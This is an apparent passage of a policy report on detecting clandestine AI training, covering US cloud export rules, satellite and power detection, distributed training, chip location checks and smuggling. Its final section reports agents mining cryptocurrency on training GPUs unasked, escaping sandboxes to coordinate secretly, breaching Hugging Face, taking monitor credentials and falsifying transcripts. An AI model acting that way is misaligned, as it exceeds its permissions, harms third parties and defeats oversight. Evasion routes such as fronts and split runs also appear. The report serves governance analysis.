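Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether an operator must add up the computing power rented by different customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site. Together they have access to about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, but none of them comes close on its own. If operators don't have to combine customers, each company could rent seven times as much without a licence.

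According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule's preamble extends the licence requirement to intermediaries, meaning customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a restricted company, take part in that training, or provide the company with models. The last category is very broad and, read literally, could cover a European developer that sells a Chinese company access to its model. It is hard to say how many of that developer's chips would count, because the same chips serve many clients.

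To show that it didn't know about a data centre's restricted customers, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's KYC process, including whether it checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from restricted countries. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, the seller is presumed to know of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers must warn buyers that they will need permission if they later begin serving restricted customers on this scale.

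This presumption may be the rule's most useful feature for detecting hidden training. A data centre that chose not to find out who its customers were used to lose nothing by it, but now it may be unable to buy more chips. However, the seller learns only what the data centre tells it, and a dishonest operator can lie.

The duties continue after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later begins giving restricted companies more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale must get a licence within 90 days, not just apply for one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to operators whose applications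 are still pending on that date.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Each report must list the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and the companies involved. BIS will then be able to check where some of the chips were first sent if they later turn up somewhere else.

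### An older rule with a different test

BIS also used the new rule's preamble to reinterpret its 2023 restriction. The agency now says that "for an entity" has always included chips for a data centre where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke the restriction under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily.

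The older 50% test is more useful for a small site that serves mainly one customer. In a data centre with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese company using 600 of them exceeds the 50% threshold but stays below 12 million TPP. The new 12 million TPP test catches large customers that use only a small share of an even larger data centre. In one with 20,000 H100s, a Chinese company could exceed 12 million TPP with less than 4% of the chips.

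Applying the older test to past sales is harder to defend. BIS's own May 2026 guidance discussed the 2023 restriction without mentioning remote users. National Law Review notes that many companies in China and Southeast Asia may be surprised to learn that arrangements they thought lawful had been violations since 2023.

### What 12 million TPP can train

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. At the 15,832 used by National Law Review, 758 H100s exceed the threshold. So do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five racks of 72 B200s each.

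The compute *C* available from a given amount of TPP is

*C* = (*A* × 10^12 / *b*) × *U* × *T*

where *A* is the aggregate TPP, *b* is the number of bits, *U* is the utilisation and *T* is the time in seconds. For 12 million TPP, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 90 days, this gives 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for a single model. With 8-bit arithmetic it would be about 4.7 × 10^24.

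The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. A restricted company that rents 20,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, while one that rents 757 for ten years doesn't. The table shows what a customer could do by staying under the threshold for a long time, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Training run | Time on 757 H100s | Unlinked sites with 757 H100s each needed to finish in 146 days |
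| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) | 4 months | 1 |
| EU threshold (10^25 FLOP) | 13 months | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) | 4 years | 11 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 27 |

Seferis and Fist's three-year standard allows about 2,700 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is strict enough for a customer that uses one site. But a customer using four unlinked sites with 757 chips each could finish the run in under three years.

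The number of sites matters because the rule adds up access only within one data centre or a group of linked ones. A customer who trains a single model across several rented clusters connects them through its own software, and it isn't clear that this makes them linked data centres. An operator that didn't know about the other clusters couldn't take them into account. Seferis and Fist's method requires someone to collect the figures from different operators, but nobody does.

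The threshold is lower than earlier ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Guidance from May 2025 advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s draw only about 0.8 megawatts at Kimpson and colleagues' figure of 1,100 watts per chip.

The threshold will become less strict if BIS leaves it unchanged. If algorithms keep improving at Epoch AI's central estimate, in three years a customer with 757 H100s could take less than five months to train a model that matches one trained today with 10^26 FLOP. The threshold already does not cover someone who alters a stolen model.

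### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply when a data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, for example in online shops and social networks, and doesn't generate anything new. The supplier has to report who the customer is, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. Katten noticed that the preamble seems to contradict this exception, because it gives operators serving such systems 90 days before they need a licence.

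Except for recommender systems, the rule is based on the number of chips, whether they are training a model or running one. This avoids most of the problems with classifying workloads. The exception brings them back in a harder form. Companies also train recommender systems, so signs of training don't contradict a customer's claim that it is using the chips for one. The operator would have to find out what kind of model is being trained, and without access to the customer's code or data, it must rely largely on the customer's word.

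### Who falls outside the rule

The rule is an export control, so it leaves most clandestine training alone. This is how it would apply to some hypothetical cases.

| Customer | Does it need a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes |
| Its Singapore subsidiary, renting the same chips | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| An unrelated Singapore company that trains a model for it on those chips | Yes, if the supplier or operator knows or has strong reason to suspect |
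| A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s inside the United States | No, under this rule |
| An American or European company hiding a run from its own regulator | No |
| A Chinese company posing as a Brazilian one | Yes, but the operator may never find out |

The rule exempts data centres in the United States because of its legal basis. National Law Review explains that the rule's text covers only exported chips, which excludes those still in the country. The January 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of American providers, but it never took effect. A restricted company may therefore face a stricter check under this rule in Malaysia than in Virginia.

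Domestic customers are an even larger gap, and the 2024 proposal wouldn't have closed it. An American company could rent 20,000 H100s and train a model using 10^26 FLOP without either measure requiring the provider to verify its identity. The EU's AI Act does cover domestic developers, but it requires them to give notice themselves. A developer trying to hide its run won't do that, and the Act doesn't require cloud providers to identify their customers.

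False identities can defeat the rule's ownership checks too. A supplier that made reasonable enquiries and was deceived probably didn't have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS's power to notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations. If an intelligence agency learns that a customer is a front, BIS can tell the supplier, who can then no longer claim ignorance, but this depends on somebody else uncovering the deception first.

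A stolen account is even harder to detect, because the identity on file is real. Neither the data centre's original check nor the seller's questions about it would reveal that someone else is now using the chips.

### Whether to close remote access

The case for the rule starts from the fact that developers can train models on chips they don't own. If a company can rent the chips it is forbidden to buy, the ban mostly makes training less convenient. The rise in chip imports to Southeast Asia suggests that companies were renting such chips on a large scale, but it isn't conclusive. According to National Law Review, some of those chips probably went on to China, which would be smuggling rather than rental.

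Egan and Heim's proposal suggests a reason to keep remote access open under supervision. A provider can monitor a tenant and cut it off, but nobody can do that to a buyer who already has the chips. A Chinese developer that trains in a foreign company's data centre gives outsiders a view of its work that they would not have if it trained on smuggled or Chinese-made chips. Closing foreign data centres to Chinese developers could push them towards using such chips.

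The argument for supervised access is right about what cloud providers could do, but before November 2026 little required them to do it, so the advantage over smuggled chips was mostly theoretical. A Malaysian operator had no general duty under US law to find out who owned its Chinese customers, and nobody was collecting the information it did have.

The rule could preserve some of that advantage. BIS will judge each application for remote access individually, whereas it normally presumes it will refuse a restricted company's application to buy advanced chips. It could grant licences on condition that the operator reports how many chips the customer uses, and perhaps what the customer trains with them. The US government would then know more about Chinese training abroad. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the government will lose sight of customers who go elsewhere. Legal 500 notes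 that BIS hasn't said what factors it will consider, so nobody can tell yet which outcome the rule will produce.

The rule also changes which runs are clandestine. A Chinese company that openly rented 5,000 H100s in Malaysia in 2025 wasn't necessarily hiding the run from anyone entitled to know about it. If it now conceals its ownership to avoid the licence requirement, it is hiding the run from the data centre and the US government.

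### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service that gives the customer none of these. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access through the cloud, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power.

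BIS's best answer is that the rule mostly regulates hardware. Governments have long barred exports for certain uses, and a requirement triggered by shipping a chip to a data centre that serves Chinese customers fits that pattern. BIS's claim that a data centre "transfers" chips when it signs up a new customer is weaker, since the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as licensing based on services. If a court rejected that claim, BIS could still control new sales, but it would have much less power over data centres that already have the chips they need.

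Congress could remove the doubt. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to the trade newspaper Digitimes (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to begin again.

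Constitutional limits on monitoring are a smaller obstacle for this rule than for a domestic one. Most of the November rule covers ownership and numbers of chips, which are on the safer side of Lu's distinction between objective measurements and the contents of a customer's work. The recommender exception and the provision on training models for others come closer to covering contents. But the data centres and most of their restricted customers are abroad, and those customers would find it harder than an American company to invoke the US Constitution.

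Extending the checks to American customers would close the largest gap, but these objections would apply in full to that extension. Congress would also have to pass a law, because BIS can't use its power over exports to regulate an American company that rents chips in Virginia.

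## Finding training on hardware no cloud provider sees

A developer that buys its chips and keeps their location secret has no cloud provider that could check its training, and a verifier can't install a meter in a building it doesn't know about. Outsiders have to find the building or trace the chips to it.

### How large a site must be to show

Large data centres are easiest to recognise by their cooling equipment, which stands outdoors where satellites can photograph it. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from these images, building permits and hardware specifications. At Meta's Eagle Mountain campus, an example in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, spinning cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances suggested that two buildings were in use. Epoch AI puts the site's computing equipment at 133 megawatts, equivalent to 151,000 H100s.

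Thermal images may show when a data centre starts operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations reveals when this happens, but SatVu sells the images and is pitching them to investors who already know where their data centre is. Searching a whole country for an unknown data centre is much harder.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, cites a satellite-image classifier that failed to recognise four data centres, the largest with a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a firm size limit for detection, and presumably nobody was trying to hide these sites.

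Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can also photograph a site from the side, but they need the country's permission or have to fly covertly. Power company records can also point to a data centre, because its demand stays high day and night while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators need access to those records, and the records won't reveal a site that generates its own power.

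Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They think this is probably too little for power use to reveal a secret data centre. At the same rate, a 10-megawatt site could run about 8,300 H100s, which would take just under a year to complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP and about five weeks to reach the EU's threshold. A 3.2-megawatt site would need three years for the same run.

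The sites that matter are also getting smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could finish the same run in less than three months.

A hidden cluster could also occupy part of an ordinary data centre. In 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart, the world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, and AI used less than a fifth of the industry's electricity. Neither satellite images nor power bills would reliably show which of these data centres contained AI chips.

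Someone hiding a much larger cluster might put it underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could support a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Such a site is easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once it is running, thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. An underground site may be easier to detect after completion, but its builders can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering.

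### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories can make them, so a verifier could start with the number produced and follow each chip from there. This would also avoid inspections of sensitive government data centres that contain no AI chips. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none were removed.

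Subtracting the chips at known sites from the total sold gives the number whose location is unknown, but with public information that number is too large to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so 21% to 70% is missing. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But 20,000 missing H100s, less than a seventh of the capacity at Eagle Mountain, would be impossible to pick out from the rest.

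A government could get a much better count by requiring owners to register their chips. It would still have to find chips that owners bought before the requirement and chose not to declare.

### Dividing a run among small sites

A developer can also divide its chips among many buildings, each too small to attract attention. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates what this would cost. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman assumes that every site stays below the registration threshold and that the authorities are actively searching for violations. The sites communicate over consumer broadband with a 100-millisecond delay and a bandwidth of 100 megabits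 per second, thousands of times less than servers in a data centre have.

Ordinary training would be hopeless on such connections, because the chips exchange results after every step. In low-communication training, each site instead works on its own copy of the model for several steps, and the sites then average their changes. This saves traffic but wastes computation. Rahman's model expresses the waste in two stages:

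*C_local* = *C_throughput* × *η*

*C_quality* = *C_local* × *χ*

*C_throughput* is the number of operations the chips perform for the run. *C_local* is the compute a single ordinary cluster would need to do the same training, and *η* is the share that remains after the losses from distribution. It is the product of four factors:

- *η_H* is the loss from letting the copies drift apart between exchanges, usually 2–10%.
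- *η_comp* is the loss from compressing the updates, about 1%.
- *η_rep* is the loss from averaging many copies that learned from different data. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is usually the largest loss.
- *η_act* applies only when one copy of the model is too large for a site and several sites have to share it.

The second stage accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than would be ideal for that much compute. *C_quality* is the compute that would produce an equally good model in one cluster without that limit, and *χ* is the share of compute that remains after this penalty.

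In the run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Multiplying by *η* (0.15) leaves 3.8 × 10^25, the compute Meta used for Llama, and multiplying that by *χ* (0.32) leaves 1.2 × 10^25. The developer therefore gets a model that an ordinary cluster could match with 5% as many operations.

| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
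| 10^24 FLOP (limit in MIRI's proposal) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

These hardware costs exclude buildings, electricity and staff. Distributing a 10^25 FLOP run makes its hardware about three times as expensive. The largest run needs about 75,000 H100s for up to two years, compared with 20,000 for 146 days in the example run.

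Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. The last column of the table doesn't support this. Even the $3.8 billion run yields a model equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the paper's figure for GPT-4 and less than a third of its figure for GPT-5. Rahman argues that the quality adjustment is too harsh on models trained with moderately more data than is optimal, since developers often deliberately use extra data to make the finished model cheaper to run. But the 51-fold excess in the largest run isn't moderate. The threat to the legal thresholds is more convincing, because they are defined by the number of training operations, regardless of the model's quality.

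The smaller runs in the table are also more believable than the larger ones. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10^26. Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to as much as 300 times the model size and 250 times the number of copies. The paper also favours the developer by assuming that it has enough fresh training data and that no site reports late. The two-year limit matters less, since Rahman finds that six-month runs would still far exceed the thresholds.

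Small sites escape thermal and electrical detection because they use so little power. Sixteen H100s draw about 19 kilowatts by Scher and Thiergart's figures, roughly as much as 18 American homes and a five-hundredth of the 10 megawatts discussed above. All 4,706 sites together would draw about 90 megawatts, but spreading that load across thousands of addresses would keep it from being conspicuous.

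### What each countermeasure would reveal

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against states and against everyone else. The ratings are judgements and don't come from the simulation.

| Countermeasure | What it would reveal | Against others | Against a state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | Chips that have moved or stopped reporting | High | Medium |
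| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever the staff know | High | Low |
| Memory threshold for registration | More small clusters that owners must declare | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | The use of one site, and perhaps its links to others | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very little | Very low | Very low |
| Limits on internet speed | Nothing, but they make training slower | High | Low |

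Internet providers could see little because the traffic is encrypted and each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average speed of an American home connection. Capping connection speeds at 10 megabits per second would raise the developer's cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to impose the cap on households too, which Rahman considers politically impossible.

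Existing proposals define a cluster's size only by its speed, so a site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed can stay below the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This memory threshold would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, says the cost of frontier-scale models would nearly double.

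A registration rule can also make a violation easier to prove. MIRI points out that the owner of a small site could deny that it was part of a larger training run, and that proving it was might be difficult. Under the rule, an inspector who finds an unregistered cluster only has to count its chips to show that it exceeds the memory limit.

Audits of chip purchases would identify the buyer before locating the sites. Splitting $441 million of purchases into small orders is a form of structuring, which banks and prosecutors already know how to detect in financial transactions. Rahman thinks spending on this scale is easy to detect when the buyer is a private company in a market economy. That is plausible for the larger runs, but a $1.6 million order, enough to exceed the limit in MIRI's proposal, wouldn't look unusual for an ordinary business.

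Whistleblower programmes become more effective as the number of sites grows, because more people have to install and repair the machines. If each person involved independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting the operation, a team of 50 would have a 5% chance of exposure and a team of 1,000 a 63% chance. The real chances are probably lower, because a technician who looks after 16 GPUs may not know what they are being used to train.

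Rewards could encourage people who know about hidden training to report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill covers illegal chip exports, so someone who reported an unauthorised training run on lawfully bought chips would get no reward. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for reports of unauthorised training.

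Inspecting one site could expose the others if inspectors find the addresses it communicates with or the people who service it. The United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that pace, inspectors looking for 4,706 sites among ordinary buildings would need a tip. Rahman also advises them to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because some forms of distributed training continue when a few sites go offline.

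Rahman concedes that none of these tools is enough on its own against a determined state. A state can approve its own purchases and threaten potential whistleblowers, and a reward offered by another government may never reach them. Rahman argues that the measures would work in combination, and MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. These are good reasons to hope that a state would be detected, but neither source estimates how likely detection is or how long it would take.

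### Checking where a chip is

Location checks use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signature that proves its identity. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Cables and network equipment slow the signal, so the chip is usually much closer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

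The method can show that a chip is still near its lawful owner, but not exactly where it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) quotes, at third hand, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers some 1,250 square miles. That accuracy is usually enough to tell whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not to lead an inspector to a particular building. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip. And if someone extracts the secret key a chip signs with, another device can answer in its place.

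Experts disagree about how many existing chips could support these checks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel engineer who thinks Nvidia would need only a firmware update, but Rahman expects many chips already in use to remain untracked until they wear out. The AI Frontiers article also cites research finding that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide. The checks can't locate a chip that never responds, though it would be a warning if many chips stopped responding at once.

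Nvidia's first version was an optional software update that could show which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia describes its newer tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a program on the host computer that sends readings to a cloud service and uses cryptography to check the hardware's integrity. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies specialising in GPU rental) outside the United States. It also plans to keep checking in person that shipped chips are where they should be, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

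Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large campus might hold. Voltgrid News reports that the company gave no start date or list of chips, and that the signed identity checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, which would exclude the H100. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing. The requirement also applies only to cloud companies, so it doesn't cover a developer that owns its chips.

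The Chip Security Act would go further. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass.

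The version in the defence bill may be weaker than the original. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so a manufacturer might be able to comply without measuring signal delays. The requirement applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not cover a hidden cluster inside the United States.

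### How smuggled chips came to light

Smuggling cases are the best available test of whether anyone notices when chips go missing. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes two prosecutions. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against three Chinese nationals accused of sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars. The article doesn't report when the shipments began or what first alerted investigators, so it doesn't show how long detection took.

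The amounts suggest that detection was slow. At the $25,000 per H100 that Rahman assumes, a billion dollars would buy 40,000 chips, twice as many as in the example cluster. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. One such transaction would buy about 4,000 H100s at that price, enough to finish the example run in two years, although smugglers probably charge more.

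Company and trade records have led to other discoveries. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of an importer that had brought in $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny. In September 2026, four years after the United States began restricting these exports, C4ADS found such routes were still active.

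## How quickly unauthorised activity was noticed and stopped

The incidents in this section involve an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency, agents that broke rules while being tested or trained, and thieves who ran machines on stolen cloud accounts. None has been shown to be clandestine frontier training, but in each case somebody had to find unauthorised activity on machines they owned or managed, and some of the reports give times to the minute.

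### Mining on a training cluster

The incident most like a theft of training compute happened at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent called ROME, reports that the agent diverted some of its training GPUs to mining cryptocurrency without being asked. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like mining.

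The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

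The paper gives no dates or response times. The agent was discovered because the firewall picked up its network traffic, and nobody reports having noticed the missing GPU time. The same firewall could easily miss an unapproved training job that used data already on the cluster, because such a job, unlike a miner, wouldn't have to communicate with the outside world.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on a test. OpenAI was using the test, called ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents had escaped from their sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

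The fullest accounts are two reports from August 2026, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the second report. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

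| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | Agents start leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI server |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI discovers the intrusion and takes the server offline |
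| 6–7 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt server and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets a new alert at 12:03 and starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source and tells Hugging Face |
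| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to the right test, which should have been enough to stop it. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Their reasoning isn't public, but a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so they may have thought the alert had an innocent explanation. An insider's unauthorised training job would likewise look like normal activity on a training cluster.

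The rebuilt server delayed the agents by less than two days. It came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and they reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. After that, no alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents until 19 July, when they received one about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours between that alert and the first shutdowns, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

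Stopping the remaining work took much longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that everything involving that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

Hugging Face noticed sooner, apparently about two days after the agents first extracted internal information early on Saturday 11 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts to get serious ones to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so weekend cover may have been part of the problem.

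Luck also helped stop the attack. METR found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process killed them. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so this wasn't a response to it. Much of the activity had already died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### Identifying the source

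On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack, though it knew they had escaped before. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not whose model it was.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These matches allowed OpenAI to connect the two cases.

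Establishing where the agents came from therefore took about a week after Hugging Face shut them out, even though both companies wanted to know. Each had part of the evidence, but neither had reason to compare evidence until the request about the credentials. Cloud providers would have the same difficulty if each hosted part of a training run.

### What the cleanup may have cost

OpenAI's report says the company preserved the compromised server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. According to METR's report, OpenAI told the investigators that the switch to a new server wiped the cache and erased all the messages on the old board. These accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's report quotes a message from May and gives exact times for others in June, so some records survived, perhaps in the preserved storage or in the agents' own transcripts.

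The outside investigators saw little of whatever OpenAI kept. The agreed period for their investigation began on 26 June, but they saw no message board activity from then until 6 July and only one agent's transcript from before the switch. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. An independent check of the agents' first period of cooperation may no longer be possible.

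The cleanup may also have caused OpenAI to miss a warning. Its responders fixed the flaw they had found, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. If they had read the old messages carefully in early July, they might have learned that agents in separate tests were working together and would probably try again. By 16:01 on 8 July, the agents had a new board.

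Leaving everything in place would also have been dangerous, because on 19 July agents running a different model used material left on the server by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Responders need to clear the live machines, but they should first save a copy somewhere the intruder can't reach.

### The records behind the reconstruction

METR's investigators worked mainly from two sets of records:

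- a copy of the second message board, which OpenAI made on 20 July and which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions

The investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them all in the time available. The investigators therefore estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to establish the order of the main events, but a court might want stronger evidence.

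The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, deliberately falsifying actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful ones might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, in which case the logs would be the better evidence.

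The message board is open to similar doubt, because OpenAI copied it a day after the agents had gained control of the machines it ran on. METR found no sign that the agents had altered it and thinks they had little reason to, but can't rule it out.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they took some time to notice. OpenAI defined the investigation's scope and supplied all the data, though it provided over a thousand transcripts when the investigators found the first set too limited.

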